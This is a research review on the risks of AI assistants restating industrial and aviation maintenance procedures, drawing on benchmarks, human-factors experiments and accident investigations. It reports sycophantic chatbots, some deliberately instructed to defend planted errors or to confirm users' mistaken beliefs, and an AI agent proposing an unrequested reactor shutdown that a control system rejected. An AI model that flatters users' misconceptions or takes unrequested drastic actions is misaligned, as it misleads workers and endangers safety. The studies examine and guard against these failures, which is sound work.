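An earlier paper, *Evaluating LLMs' Reasoning Over Ordered Procedural Steps* (Anika and Miah, 2025), tested five small models on shuffled recipes with six to eight steps, leaving out recipes in which the order didn't matter much. Qwen3 8B did best, putting 71 percent of steps in exactly the right position. GPT-4o mini, after seeing three worked examples, fell from 73 percent on six-step recipes to 56 percent on eight-step ones. These scores aren't comparable with those in *StepBench*, which counts whole procedures. But *StepBench* also tested Qwen3 8B, which put 39.8 percent of procedures in order, compared with 63.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Ordering has therefore improved, although long sequences are still difficult.

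An assistant given the manual page has an easier task, because it can copy the order of the steps. A weakness in ordering steps matters more when retrieval supplies fragments from several pages, ranked by how well they match the question. The model then has to reconstruct the order, and a procedure that continues over a page break could be supplied with its second half first.

*StepBench* offers little evidence about warnings because GPT-4.1 edited the articles before the test, removing asides and optional steps and sometimes changing the order. This editing is also a small test of restatement. Three people checked each of 200 edited procedures, and in 81.5 percent of cases at least two of them judged the procedure correct. Some of the faults may have been in the original articles, and GPT-4.1 is an old model, but an error rate of nearly a fifth is high for instructions that were mostly short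 and simple.

### Finding errors in laboratory protocols

Biology protocols resemble maintenance procedures more closely, because they have exact quantities and later steps depend on earlier ones. In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could find errors in 2,649 protocols, many of which contained planted errors. These included wrong operations, materials and conditions, and steps that relied on something an earlier step had not done. The researchers trained a checker for this task, also called BioPRM.

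| Model | Faulty steps found | Flagged steps that were faulty | Correct protocols wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 57% | 41% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 56% | 36% | 50% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 51% | 67% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 24% | 5% |
| BioPRM | 70% | 85% | 9% |

Newer general models find far more errors than Llama 3.1 8B, but GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 also raise many false alarms. Neither is its developer's strongest model. BioPRM is built on a version of Llama 3.1 8B, so its result suggests that training for the task can matter more than using a newer or larger model. However, BioPRM has an advantage because it was trained on errors made in much the same way as the test errors. If a general model noticed a real flaw that nobody had planted, that would count as a false alarm.

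The models also had to judge each protocol without seeing the original. An assistant that can compare its answer with the manual page should find a dropped step much more easily than these models did. The scores are more relevant when the page itself is incomplete and the assistant has to notice that something is missing.

*LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that repairs faulty protocols as well as finding them. Its test set contains 2,000 protocols with four types of planted defects, two of which closely resemble restatement errors. One removes a critical step, such as stopping a chemical reaction before washing the cells. The other replaces an exact instruction with a vague one, so that "add 500 µL of PBS" becomes "add an appropriate amount of buffer". The system corrected errors better than leading general models.

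It is risky for an assistant to repair an approved procedure, because if the model wrongly identifies a step as missing, its repair will add a step that doesn't belong. Li and colleagues' system reduces this risk by comparing each repair with the original text, recording the evidence for the change, and leaving any ambiguity that the evidence can't settle to a person. A maintenance assistant could similarly tell the worker that a step seems to be missing without supplying one.

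### Following a procedure from start to finish

An assistant may also have to work through a procedure and apply its conditions to a particular case. Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SOP-Bench* with more than 1,800 tasks in ten areas of work, including aircraft inspection and the classification of dangerous goods. AI agents had to read an operating procedure and use software tools to carry it out. On average, agents designed to call tools directly completed 27 percent of the tasks, and agents designed to alternate written reasoning with actions completed 48 percent.

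The difficulty came from branches, vague wording, irrelevant background and tools with overlapping functions more than from length. All but one of the procedures had fewer than 1,500 tokens, or roughly two or three pages, and the aircraft inspection procedure had 834. When an agent had many more tools than it needed, it almost always called a wrong one, so the scores measure tool use as well as reading. The results date from June 2025, and current agents would probably do much better.

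Short procedures can leave out background knowledge that a model needs to interpret them correctly. In *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents*, Nakayama, Sota and colleagues (2026) had a model turn concise business procedures into steps that software could run. Across eight workflows, only 12 percent of the results did what was intended. This rose to 58 percent when the researchers supplied the missing knowledge separately.

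Writers keep procedures brief because experienced workers can fill the gaps. An AI assistant may fill them with steps that are usual elsewhere, and if it shortens the text further, it leaves workers more gaps to fill.

### Rebuilding nuclear procedures in structured form

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory are converting paper procedures for nuclear plants into machine-readable data, with steps, conditions and branches as separate items. An AI model has less freedom in this format than when it writes a paragraph, so it should be less likely to drop a condition unnoticed.

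In *Structured Digitization of Nuclear Power Plant Operating Procedures Using Large Language Models*, Kim, Ulrich and colleagues give the model strict rules about format and hierarchy and compare its output with versions that people prepared. Their conference abstract includes no error rates. In *Beyond Digitization*, Ulrich, Kim and colleagues report that, of several conversion methods, having people refine the model's instructions produced the output closest to the source documents. Conversion still required a lot of human judgement, especially for branching conditions, parallel actions and contingencies.

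Restating a procedure is hard even for people. *Digital Procedure Systems for Nuclear Reactors*, by Ulrich, Folk and colleagues, describes converting three paper procedures for a test facility for very small reactors. Even if the paper text were clear, the team would have to decide how to group the steps, represent the branches and keep enough context visible. The project's slides include the remark that "you almost have to be an operator to build these". An assistant makes similar decisions whenever it restates a procedure, and the worker sees only the result.

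Once someone has built and checked the structured version, other software can enforce it. *A Traceable AI-Agent Operation Framework Using Graph-Based Procedures* (Park, McComb and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that links each step of a simulated nuclear procedure to the actions it allows. When an AI agent proposed shutting down the reactor at a step that did not call for it, the system rejected the action. It also rejected a valve setting of 1.5 because the maximum was 1. The prototype has only 25 possible actions, and if the conversion had lost a condition, the system would enforce the faulty version just as strictly.

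### Lines that are rarely needed

Many lines in a procedure are there only for when something goes wrong. Leaving out unlikely details is therefore riskier when summarizing a procedure than when summarizing a news article, where it usually harms no one.

In *Data-Driven Reduced-Order Models of Control Room Procedural Execution*, Karnik, Kim and colleagues studied an emergency procedure for a nuclear plant that has lost all AC power to its safety equipment. They traced the path an operator would take through its 36 main steps under 96 combinations of plant conditions. Steps such as confirming that the reactor and turbine had shut down were on nearly every path, but many of the backup instructions, for when a step doesn't produce the expected response, were on only some. The 96 combinations are not equally likely in reality, so the results show how the document branches, not how often operators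 need each line. A summary that kept only the most commonly used steps would still lose many of the backup instructions, which operators need when equipment has already failed.

The same applies to the pump. Suppose the gauge reads above zero on one job in 200. An answer without step 6 would give the right result on the other 199. If a company tried the assistant on 20 jobs, the condition would have only about a 10 percent chance of mattering even once, so the trial would probably end with no complaints.

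Software that learns from past summaries what is important could have the same bias. Lin and colleagues trained their omission detector on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common, which is reasonable if the clinicians included what mattered. Technicians' notes may be a worse guide because people tend to write down what they use often.

### Short answers and unread manuals

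The main argument for short answers is that many workers already skip the full document, especially on familiar tasks, and so miss its warnings. A short answer that includes the warning could therefore be safer in practice, even if it is less complete.

Whether an assistant makes the work safer depends on how often workers see the critical line. Suppose they read every answer from the assistant, and the answer includes the line 80 percent of the time. If they would otherwise have read that part of the manual on 40 percent of jobs, the assistant doubles the number of jobs on which they see the line. If they would have read it on 90 percent of jobs, the assistant reduces that number. These figures are invented, but they show why an assistant's accuracy alone can't determine whether it makes the work safer.

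However, workers will probably ask mostly about unfamiliar tasks, for which they would otherwise take more care to read the procedure. This considerably weakens the case for summaries. But a colleague or an old notebook could omit the same line, and none of these studies compared an assistant's omissions with a colleague's.

The comparison also leaves out what workers believe they have read. Someone who has read a tidy eight-step answer may think it is the whole procedure, so they have less reason to check for missing steps than someone working from memory, who knows they haven't consulted the manual.

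A reasonable compromise is to shorten the explanations and background but quote every step, condition, limit and warning exactly, in the original order. This prevents most of the errors in the table if the software copies the text instead of having the model retype it. The answer would be longer than a summary, and some workers would skip parts of it. A tablet could show one step at a time, with any warning on the same screen as its step.

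For the pump, this would save almost no reading, since nearly every line is essential. On a job with as much paperwork as the A320 brake connector, an assistant could save most of the reading by leaving out documents that don't apply and keeping the remaining instructions as written.

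## What workers do with the assistant's answer

People who trust an automated aid too much can make two kinds of error, both of which are forms of automation bias. They make an error of commission when they follow the aid's recommendation even though other information within reach shows that it is wrong. They make an error of omission when they miss something because the aid didn't mention it.

With the caustic pump, a worker could make an error of commission by closing the drain because the assistant's answer includes that step, or an error of omission by never looking at the pressure gauge because the answer left it out. A general habit of doubting what the assistant writes may not help much with the omission.

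Workers can also ignore good advice. Suppose the assistant correctly tells a worker to stop if the gauge reads above zero, but the worker loosens the bolts anyway because the drain looks dry. Training that makes people more suspicious of an assistant could reduce automation bias but also make this failure more common.

Few experiments have studied what workers do with an AI assistant's answers in industrial work. The most relevant one tested an AI decision-support system, rather than a language model, in a simulated chemical plant. The experiments with language models used ordinary computer tasks.

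### The formaldehyde plant experiment

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe how 92 volunteers ran the control room of a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Most were master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino in Italy, with some doctoral students and professors. They had up to 45 minutes of training and then dealt with three faults, always in the same order:

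- **Tank pressure:** The automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails, and the operator has to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand.
- **Nitrogen supply:** The main nitrogen supply fails. The operator has to switch to a backup, which starts slowly, and control the pump in the meantime.
- **Reactor cooling:** A temperature controller fails and alarms flood in. Only a field operator can repair the fault, so the control room operator has to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes.

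The researchers split the volunteers into four groups of 23. The baseline group had paper procedures and a list of alarms that all looked alike. Another group had paper procedures and alarms coloured by priority. The on-screen group had coloured alarms and could open the procedures on a display. The AI group had everything the on-screen group had, plus a box of suggestions.

The suggestions came from two programs. One was an influence diagram, a model that uses probabilities and expert knowledge of the plant to work out what has gone wrong and which action is best. It selected a procedure and showed only the steps that suited the current situation. The other program had learned by trial and error to recommend exact control settings. If a recommended setting fell outside the influence diagram's reasonable range, the operator saw only the range. This design is much less likely to produce invented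 steps than a language model is.

### Faster recovery but no clear drop in errors

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared the groups' performance using data from 87 of the participants. Each row of the table compares a group with the one that had the next lower level of support.

| Support added | Tank pressure | Nitrogen supply | Reactor cooling, with alarm flood |
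|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured alarms | Fewer alarms went off | No significant difference | Fewer errors, and the reactor stayed under control for longer |
| On-screen procedures | Faster response | Fewer poor performances, but also fewer of the best ones | No significant difference in outcome |
| AI suggestions | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, less serious consequences | No significant difference in outcome |

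The AI group was faster on the first two faults, by a margin too large to attribute to chance. But the AI could detect a fault before any alarm went off, so some of the benefit came from early warning, which an assistant that only answers questions would not provide.

The AI group also had better "overall performance" on these two faults, but the researchers graded overall performance by recovery time, so this adds little to the recovery-time result. They also reported that the AI group's control settings were more accurate, but they had filled in six missing accuracy values with zeros. They measured accuracy as the squared difference from the recommended setting, so each zero counted as a perfect score.

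The error rate is closer to what a safety manager would want to know. For the tank faults, it measures whether operators got the pressure rising or back to normal without a shutdown, and for the reactor, whether the temperature reached its highest alarm. The AI made no significant difference to the error rate for any of the three faults. With only 21 people in each of the two groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

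Colouring the alarms was the only change that significantly lowered the error rate, and it did so only during the alarm flood. That was one of 31 statistical tests on the same pair of groups, so the result may be due to chance. Still, coloured alarms are much cheaper than an AI system, and a plant with unresolved alarm problems should probably fix those first.

An earlier experiment did find fewer errors. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 32 graduate students used a system that helps nuclear operators identify the right procedure for an abnormal situation. The system cut both errors and decision time by 25 percent. An aid may be more useful for finding the right procedure than for guiding someone through it, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

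### Workload and awareness of the plant

The evidence on workload mostly favours the AI. In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) compared 21 participants who had the AI with 20 who didn't. Adjusted for their size beforehand, the AI users' pupils were 5 to 9 percent smaller during critical alarms. The researchers interpret this as a sign of less mental effort, but pupils also respond to brightness, and the AI users had an extra panel to look at. Pulse, skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly between the groups.

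The team's papers differ on whether the AI helped people understand what was happening in the plant. In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) warn that this understanding may decline as operators come to depend on the system. Abbas and colleagues, using data from 47 participants in the same experiment, report that it increased.

The researchers measured awareness differently in the AI group. During each fault, they asked most participants which alarm to check first and why it had gone off, but they asked the AI group what the AI's suggestion was about and whether it was clear. Someone could answer the AI group's questions well by reading the suggestion box, with little idea of what the plant was doing. The results therefore don't show whether the AI users understood the plant better or worse than the others, which matters a great deal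 if the aid ever fails.

### Skipped steps and abandoned suggestions

In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), some participants accidentally skipped crucial steps while using the AI and failed to solve the problem. Several did not notice its suggestions straight away, although the box showing them had a blinking button to attract attention.

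These observations show that people may skip steps even when they have a short, tailored list. It is unclear whether the AI caused them to skip steps, because the observations come without counts and people in every group made errors.

Many participants preferred the on-screen procedures to the AI. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they didn't have time to work through a full procedure. This is understandable, but it meant they were relying on the AI's advice when they had little time to check it.

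Other participants tried to follow the AI and the on-screen procedure together. This sometimes confused them, and when the two seemed to conflict, they stopped using the AI. The conflicts may not have been real, because the AI gave a shortened version of the same procedure, and someone reading both can mistake a missing step for a disagreement.

When an assistant summarises a manual, a technician careful enough to check the cited page may find different wording and more steps, and then has to decide whether the assistant shortened the procedure or got it wrong. This is one reason for assistants to quote the steps exactly.

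Abbas and colleagues found that the further participants' control settings were from the AI's suggestions, the worse the consequences tended to be. Ignoring the suggestions seems to have made the outcomes worse, but part of the correlation could run the other way, because an operator who has already lost control of the plant will probably stray from the suggestions.

Participants also disregarded human advice. During the alarm flood, a supervisor told them to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, and none of them did. Some also abandoned correct actions and tried something else because they couldn't tell whether the actions were working. Distrust of AI is therefore only part of the explanation. People also find it hard to stick to any advice while alarms are going off and the plant doesn't seem to respond.

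The experiment is closer to real plant work than most research on AI advice, since it had written procedures, alarms and a time limit. But the operators were mainly students, and there was no risk of an explosion. More importantly, the researchers treated the AI's suggestions as optimal throughout. Because they never deliberately gave participants wrong advice, the experiment provides almost no evidence about errors of commission.

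### Planted errors in a chatbot's answers

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether people accept wrong advice by giving 77 participants, recruited from two universities, a chatbot based on GPT-4 with false information planted in its answers. Participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They had 15 minutes for each task and could use a search engine.

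The errors were plausible and specific. For example, sneezing flushes out particulates according to the article, but cells according to the chatbot's summary. The researchers instructed the chatbot to defend its errors if anyone objected.

Liu and colleagues recorded clicks, scrolling and typing, then looked for patterns associated with accepting more of the false information. In the travel task, heavily reliant participants copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing them. Less reliant participants pasted one to three times and sometimes changed the text. In the article task, some of the less reliant participants began by reading the task page, a pattern that never appeared among the most reliant.

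In the survival quiz, less reliant participants read the chatbot's answer and then did the ranking themselves, while heavily reliant participants went back to the chatbot for each item, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds. A maintenance technician who checks the tablet before every step would produce a similar pattern, but companies often want technicians to do this. Software that flagged the pattern as overreliance would flag some of the most conscientious workers.

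More worryingly, nine participants in the quiz paused, apparently because they had doubts, and questioned the chatbot, but still relied heavily on its answers. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" Another participant reported discussing a disagreement with the chatbot until "it convinced me". These people had done the hard part, noticing that something might be wrong, but then asked the chatbot that had made the error to resolve their doubts.

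The article task most resembles looking something up in a manual, because participants had the original text and could compare the summary with it. One participant who relied heavily on the assistant gave the summary a "rough review" and judged it basically consistent with the article. A worker who only glances at the manual page could miss a changed torque value in the same way.

These patterns are correlations, and the researchers selected them from 154 clusters of behaviour, so some may not hold up in another sample. People may also copy a lot of text simply because they are short of time or don't care about the task. A technician who has to sign for the work has much more reason to check the answer than someone planning a day in Copenhagen, where a bad plan would not hurt anyone.

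### "It's 45, right?"

The way a worker asks a question can make a wrong answer more likely. Language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had become too agreeable, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) tested how an agreeable chatbot affects people's work. The researchers asked 24 undergraduates to fix two small machine-learning programs, each with four planted mistakes. Every student used an agreeable chatbot for one program and a more corrective one for the other. Both ran on GPT-4.1, but the agreeable one had been instructed to support the student's beliefs, right or wrong.

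With the corrective chatbot, students closed an average of 49.3 percent of the gap between the faulty program's score and the score with every mistake fixed, compared with 4.8 percent with the agreeable chatbot. Individual results varied widely, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Seventeen of the 24 students (71 percent) didn't notice that one chatbot was more agreeable, and they rated the two about equally helpful and reliable. Some blamed themselves for asking poor questions. A company that judges its assistant by workers' ratings could therefore miss this problem.

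The gap between the chatbots is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use. Both chatbots received a description of the student's misunderstanding from a separate model that had seen the solutions. The corrective chatbot therefore had information that a normal assistant wouldn't have, while the agreeable one was instructed to go along with errors. The experiment shows how much damage agreement can do, but it didn't measure how often an ordinary assistant agrees with a mistake.

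The agreeable chatbot did much worse than the corrective one only when the question contained a misconception. Before the main experiment, the researchers put 80 questions with a misconception and 80 open questions to both chatbots, and had another AI model judge which answer was more accurate. On the questions with a misconception, the judge preferred the corrective chatbot 68 percent of the time and the agreeable one 23 percent. On the open questions, the split was 52.5 to 45 percent, which could easily be chance.

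In pilot tests too, the two chatbots behaved alike when students asked something like "tell me what's wrong with the code". So in the main experiment, the researchers had students write down their own theories first, which encouraged them to ask the kind of question that leads a chatbot to agree.

Technicians often already have an answer in mind when they ask a question. Suppose a manual gives a torque of 54 newton-metres for a bolt, and a technician who remembers 45 asks the assistant, "It's 45, right?" Including the number in the question can lead to a wrong answer. A keyword search may favour a page that contains 45, perhaps for a similar bolt, and the model may then be biased towards confirming it. If the assistant replies only "Yes, that's correct", the technician has no other figure to compare with the remembered one.

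The technician seems to have two sources for the torque value of 45, but the assistant may have taken that number from the question, so its answer isn't an independent check. Asking "What is the torque for this bolt?" is better because the assistant has to produce a number, and a reply of 54 would at least reveal the disagreement.

Asking the assistant "are you sure?" after it answers is a weak check. Liu and colleagues cite research in which models changed correct answers when users challenged them, and other research in which models kept wrong ones. A changed answer may be a correction or only a reaction to the worker's apparent doubt.

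A corrective answer can also fail to change a user's mind. One student in Bo and colleagues' experiment was convinced that a program wasn't overfitting (learning its training examples too closely to work well on new ones). The corrective chatbot explained that it was. The student ignored the advice, left the problem unfixed and later rated the chatbot as unreliable because it had disagreed.

### Novices and experts

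Experienced workers probably catch more wrong answers than novices, but this is partly guesswork because none of these experiments compared the two groups on the same task. One student told Bo and colleagues that false information is easy to spot in a field you know well but was hard to spot in this task.

However, experts may also ask more leading questions. A novice who doesn't know a torque value has to ask what it is, while someone who has done the job 50 times might ask, "It's 45, right?" If the value changed in the last revision, the error comes from that experience. The novice is more likely to get an answer that isn't influenced by the question, but is less able to tell if it's wrong.

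In Bo and colleagues' experiment, the agreeable chatbot did less damage to the beliefs of students who used AI often, but those students were no more likely to notice that it was agreeable. With 24 participants, this is only a hint, but it gives little support to the idea that workers will learn to detect the problem just by using an assistant every day.

### Quiet shifts and time pressure

The evidence on time pressure is also indirect. Liu and colleagues gave everyone the same 15 minutes and acknowledge that the limit may explain some of the copying. In the formaldehyde experiment, the alarm flood always came last, so its effects can't be separated from those of tiredness and the difficulty of the fault.

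Even so, the group comparison found almost no benefit during the alarm flood, although Abbas and colleagues suggest that their system could be particularly useful when too many alarms arrive at once. That should worry anyone who wants an assistant mainly for emergencies. The fault may have been a hard test, because nobody could repair it from the control room, which left the AI less to contribute. With a language-model assistant, the operator would also have to stop and type a question, which would be a further disadvantage.

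On a quiet shift, a worker has time to check the assistant's answer against the manual page, but may not keep doing so if the assistant is nearly always right. Suppose one answer in 100 is wrong and a technician asks five questions per shift. The technician would get a wrong answer about once every 20 shifts and might not recognise it. After a few months of finding no errors, it would be natural to stop checking. The formaldehyde experiment took about two hours per person and the chatbot experiments about an hour and a half, which is too short for people to get out of the habit of checking.

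## Predicting which misreadings cause harm

Most misreadings do little damage. If an assistant gives the wrong part number for a cabin reading light, the technician finds that the part doesn't fit and looks it up again. A few misreadings could kill someone, and no company can check every answer with equal care, so it needs to know in advance which tasks are dangerous to get wrong. Four questions about a task help to sort them:

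- How bad could the result be?
- Does the error show at once, or does it stay hidden?
- Can anyone still undo the step when the error comes to light?
- Would a later test reveal it?

Three accidents show why these questions matter. None involved an AI assistant, so the claim that a particular misreading could lead to the same physical state is an inference.

### The bolts on British Airways flight 5390

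On 10 June 1990, a BAC One-Eleven airliner was climbing through 17,300 feet over Oxfordshire when its left windscreen blew out. The escaping air pulled the captain halfway through the opening. Cabin crew held on to him for more than 20 minutes until the co-pilot landed at Southampton, and all 87 people on board survived.

Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) traced the failure to a windscreen change 27 hours earlier. Its *Report on the accident to BAC One-Eleven, G-BJRT over Didcot, Oxfordshire* (1992) describes how a shift maintenance manager fitted the new windscreen himself in the early hours. The windscreen needed 90 bolts with part number A211-8D. He glanced at the maintenance manual, then took an old bolt to the stores and matched it by eye without checking the parts catalogue.

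Of the bolts the manager fitted, 84 were A211-8C, which are about 0.026 inches thinner than the correct bolts but have the same thread pitch. They screwed in, but the nuts barely gripped them. In later tests, the threads of such bolts slipped at an average of 4.7 inch-pounds, while the manual called for a torque of 15. The manager had asked the storeman to set the torque screwdriver to 20 and mistook the slipping threads for the tool releasing at that value.

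The old windscreen had the wrong bolts too. Of the 80 that investigators recovered, 78 were A211-7D, which have the right diameter but are 0.1 inches too short. Both wrong part numbers differ from the right one by a single character, but the short bolts held the old windscreen in place for four years, while the bolts on the new one failed on the first flight. The size of an error in the text is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it will cause.

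An assistant could plausibly make either mistake. The catalogue page for this aircraft had a drawing that showed only the A211-7D, the bolt for the small window next to the windscreen. The right number for the windscreen bolts was in the text. An assistant that relied on the drawing would give the technician the number for the short bolts. To reproduce the accident, it would have to write C instead of D at the end of the part number, and nothing on the page makes that error especially likely. But a technician who received the wrong number would have trouble noticing, because the bolts are too small to carry a part number and only their packets have one.

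The windscreen had far more bolts than it needed to withstand the cabin pressure. Spare bolts protect against a few bad ones, but they are little help when one wrong choice makes 84 of them bad. The British rules of the time did not account for this. They required a second inspection at "vital points", where a single faulty assembly could cause a catastrophe, but the regulator did not apply the term to parts with many fasteners. Nobody had to inspect the manager's work or pressurise the cabin on the ground. The AAIB concluded that an independent inspection would very probably have found the error.

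### The skipped steps before Air Midwest flight 5481

On 8 January 2003, a Beech 1900D crashed just after take-off from Charlotte, North Carolina, killing all 21 people on board. According to the NTSB's *Loss of Pitch Control During Takeoff* (2004), the problem began two nights earlier, when a mechanic found too much slack in the cables to the elevator, the tail surface that pilots use to raise or lower the nose.

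The manual had no separate procedure for adjusting the cable tension, only one for rigging the whole elevator system. The mechanic and his inspector chose the steps that seemed to concern tension and skipped nine others that applied. When they finished, the elevator could move only about 7 degrees nose-down, half as far as it should have.

The aircraft then made nine flights without reported difficulty. The tail is about 15 feet above the ground, and investigators who knew about the fault couldn't see an obvious change from below. Three pilots who tried the controls of a test aircraft with the correct rigging and then the faulty rigging noticed no difference. The tenth flight was overweight and had its load too far back, so it needed more nose-down elevator than the aircraft had. The NTSB concluded that neither the rigging nor the load would have caused the accident alone.

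One of the skipped steps, calibrating the flight data recorder, would probably have exposed the fault. It required the mechanic to set the elevator to 14 degrees nose down, which he could not have done. He skipped it because he thought it was unnecessary for adjusting the cables. But the procedure had no functional check at the end, so this step was in effect its only test of full elevator travel.

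Suppose a mechanic asks an assistant how to adjust the elevator cable tension on this aircraft. The question implies that a short procedure exists, and the assistant could easily compose one from the steps that mention tension. The assistant would then leave out the recorder calibration for the same reason the mechanic did. The correct answer would be that the manual has only the full rigging procedure.

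This omission alone might not cause the elevator to be rigged incorrectly. In a ground test, investigators produced almost the same fault by fitting a locating pin behind a lever instead of through it. The assistant's answer would have left out the step that could reveal such a mistake.

### The start-up at Bayer CropScience

On 28 August 2008, a 4,500-gallon vessel exploded at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, and two workers died. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigated. The CSB's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) explains that the vessel's job was to destroy leftover methomyl, an insecticide, by breaking it down in hot solvent. Methomyl gives off heat as it breaks down, so the start-up had to follow a certain order:

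1. Fill the vessel to about 30 percent with solvent.
2. Start the circulation pump.
3. Heat the solvent to about 135°C and confirm from a sample that it contains almost no methomyl.
4. Open the feed valve and let the methomyl solution in.

The solvent dilutes the methomyl and absorbs its heat, and the high temperature destroys the methomyl before it can build up. During the restart, operators didn't add the solvent or heat the vessel. At about 4 a.m. they began feeding concentrated methomyl into the cold, nearly empty vessel. Two automatic controls, called interlocks, should have kept the feed valve shut until conditions were right. Operators had bypassed one, as some operators usually did during start-ups, and programmers had left the other bypassed.

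An operator who noticed the mistake that morning could have closed the valve while the vessel still held little methomyl. But the night shift didn't tell the day shift that the feed was on. The circulation pump started at 6:14 p.m., and the temperature began to rise soon afterwards. The operator in the control room thought the heater was working, but its steam valve was closed and the heat came from the chemicals in the vessel.

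The pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25 p.m. The operator switched to full cooling and sent two colleagues to look for a blocked vent, and at 10:33 the vessel exploded. According to the CSB, even full cooling could not have stopped the reaction by then. The vessel contained at least 40 percent methomyl, and its pressure relief system could handle only 1 or 2 percent. Laboratory samples would have given warning slowly, because each result took more than an hour. Whether a step can still be reversed when someone discovers the problem therefore matters more than whether it is reversible in principle.

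An assistant could produce the same state by listing the feed step before the solvent and heating steps. It might also give the steps for normal running, which assume the vessel is already full and hot. Active interlocks would have stopped the operator in either case, so the misreading would have caused harm only because of the plant's existing bad habit of running with them inactive.

Units could also cause trouble here. One operator said that the old control system showed the level as a percentage and the new one showed it in gallons, and operators had attached conversion sheets to the console. The start-up procedure was an unapproved draft that lacked the details of the new system, so an assistant could quote it accurately and still give a number that didn't match the screen.

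### Ranking a task

An error does no harm if something reveals it in time and someone can still reverse it. Both conditions are necessary, which suggests a simple rule:

- **High:** The error could kill or seriously injure someone, and no sign or test would reliably reveal it while there is still time to undo it.
- **Medium:** The error could kill or seriously injure someone, but a sign or test would normally reveal it in time. Errors that could cause only expensive damage also belong here if nothing would reveal them.
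- **Low:** Everything else.

Some companies instead score each question from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores, but a minor fault that is hidden and permanent could then outrank a fatal one. Under the rule used here, a task with a trivial result stays in the lowest group whatever the other answers are.

| | British Airways 5390 | Air Midwest 5481 | Bayer CropScience |
|---|---|---|---|
| How bad? | Could have killed everyone on board | Killed 21 people | Killed two people |
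| Did it show at once? | The bolt heads sat too deep, but the manager's hand and position hid them | No, the aircraft made nine flights first | No, the rising temperature looked like normal heating |
| Could anyone undo it? | Easily, until take-off | Easily, until take-off | Yes at first, but not by the time of the alarm |
| Would a later test reveal it? | The rules required none | Yes, but the mechanic skipped it | Possibly, but operators took no sample from the vessel |

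All three rank as high, but this doesn't prove that the rule works, because the questions come from these same accidents. The AAIB suggests that the windscreen may have been the only critical item on that aircraft where such a chain of errors could have gone unnoticed. A proper trial would apply the rule to a large number of ordinary tasks, many of which never caused trouble, but nobody has done this.

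People can also answer the questions wrongly. In 2005, a team at the Bayer plant spent 12 days studying the hazards of the methomyl process. The team treated a high concentration in the stream feeding the vessel as having "no consequence", partly because it assumed that operators followed the procedure and that the interlocks were always on. A ranking should describe the job as people actually do it, so an interlock that operators regularly bypass or a test that they usually skip should count as missing.

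For the same reason, an assistant can't do the ranking from the documents alone. The Bayer procedure was correct that the interlocks should prevent a cold feed, but operators knew that they often didn't.

### Misreadings in maintenance and plant work

The table applies the rule to misreadings of critical steps. The same misreading of a step about a reading light would be rated low. The ratings are predictions based on the accidents and how the equipment works, and no study has tested them.

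| Misreading | Aircraft maintenance | Chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value or part number | **High.** A wrong torque or bolt can look right and hold until the part is under load. | **High.** If an alarm limit is too high, the alarm stays silent when operators need it. |
| Missing isolation step | **High.** A control surface that still has power can move and crush someone. | **High.** A pipe under pressure sprays as soon as the worker opens it. |
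| Missing test step | **High.** The aircraft can fly with a fault that only the test would reveal. | **Medium.** A leak or a bad pump usually shows soon after start-up, though a faulty safety shutdown may not. |
| Changed order | **Medium.** Parts often won't go together in the wrong order, and the technician can start again. | **High.** A wrong start-up order can begin a reaction that nobody can stop. |
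| Lost condition | **Medium.** A parked aircraft changes little during the job, and a final test often shows the mistake. | **High.** Opening a valve can be safe at one pressure and deadly at another. |
| Reversed negative | **Medium.** A seal that the technician should have replaced may leak, but a leak check normally shows it. | **High.** "Do not open the drain" becomes an instruction to release the contents. |
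| Softened requirement | **High.** A technician may skip a second inspection that sounds optional. | **High.** A worker may enter a tank without testing the air. |
| Late warning | **High.** A compressed spring can injure the technician before they read on. | **High.** Acid can burn the worker before they read about the face shield. |
| Instruction for another version | **High.** The torque matches the cited page, so a quick check of the page finds nothing wrong. | **Medium.** Valve numbers from another unit often don't exist on this one, so the operator notices. |
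| Added step | **Medium.** Inspectors can often see unwanted sealant or grease. | **High.** Closing an extra valve can trap pressure. |

The plant column has more high ratings because a running process leaves less time to undo an error. The maintenance column is therefore the better guide for plant equipment that is shut down, and the plant column is the better guide for an aircraft engine that is running.

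Whether a wrong number is too high or too low also matters. An alarm limit that is too low makes the alarm sound repeatedly, so someone soon corrects it, but one that is too high goes unnoticed until the process passes the safe limit. A torque that is far too high may snap the bolt during tightening, while one that is too low may leave a joint that loosens months later. Because workers correct the errors they notice, those that remain will tend to be in the more dangerous direction, even if the assistant errs equally often in both.

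### How many errors would get through?

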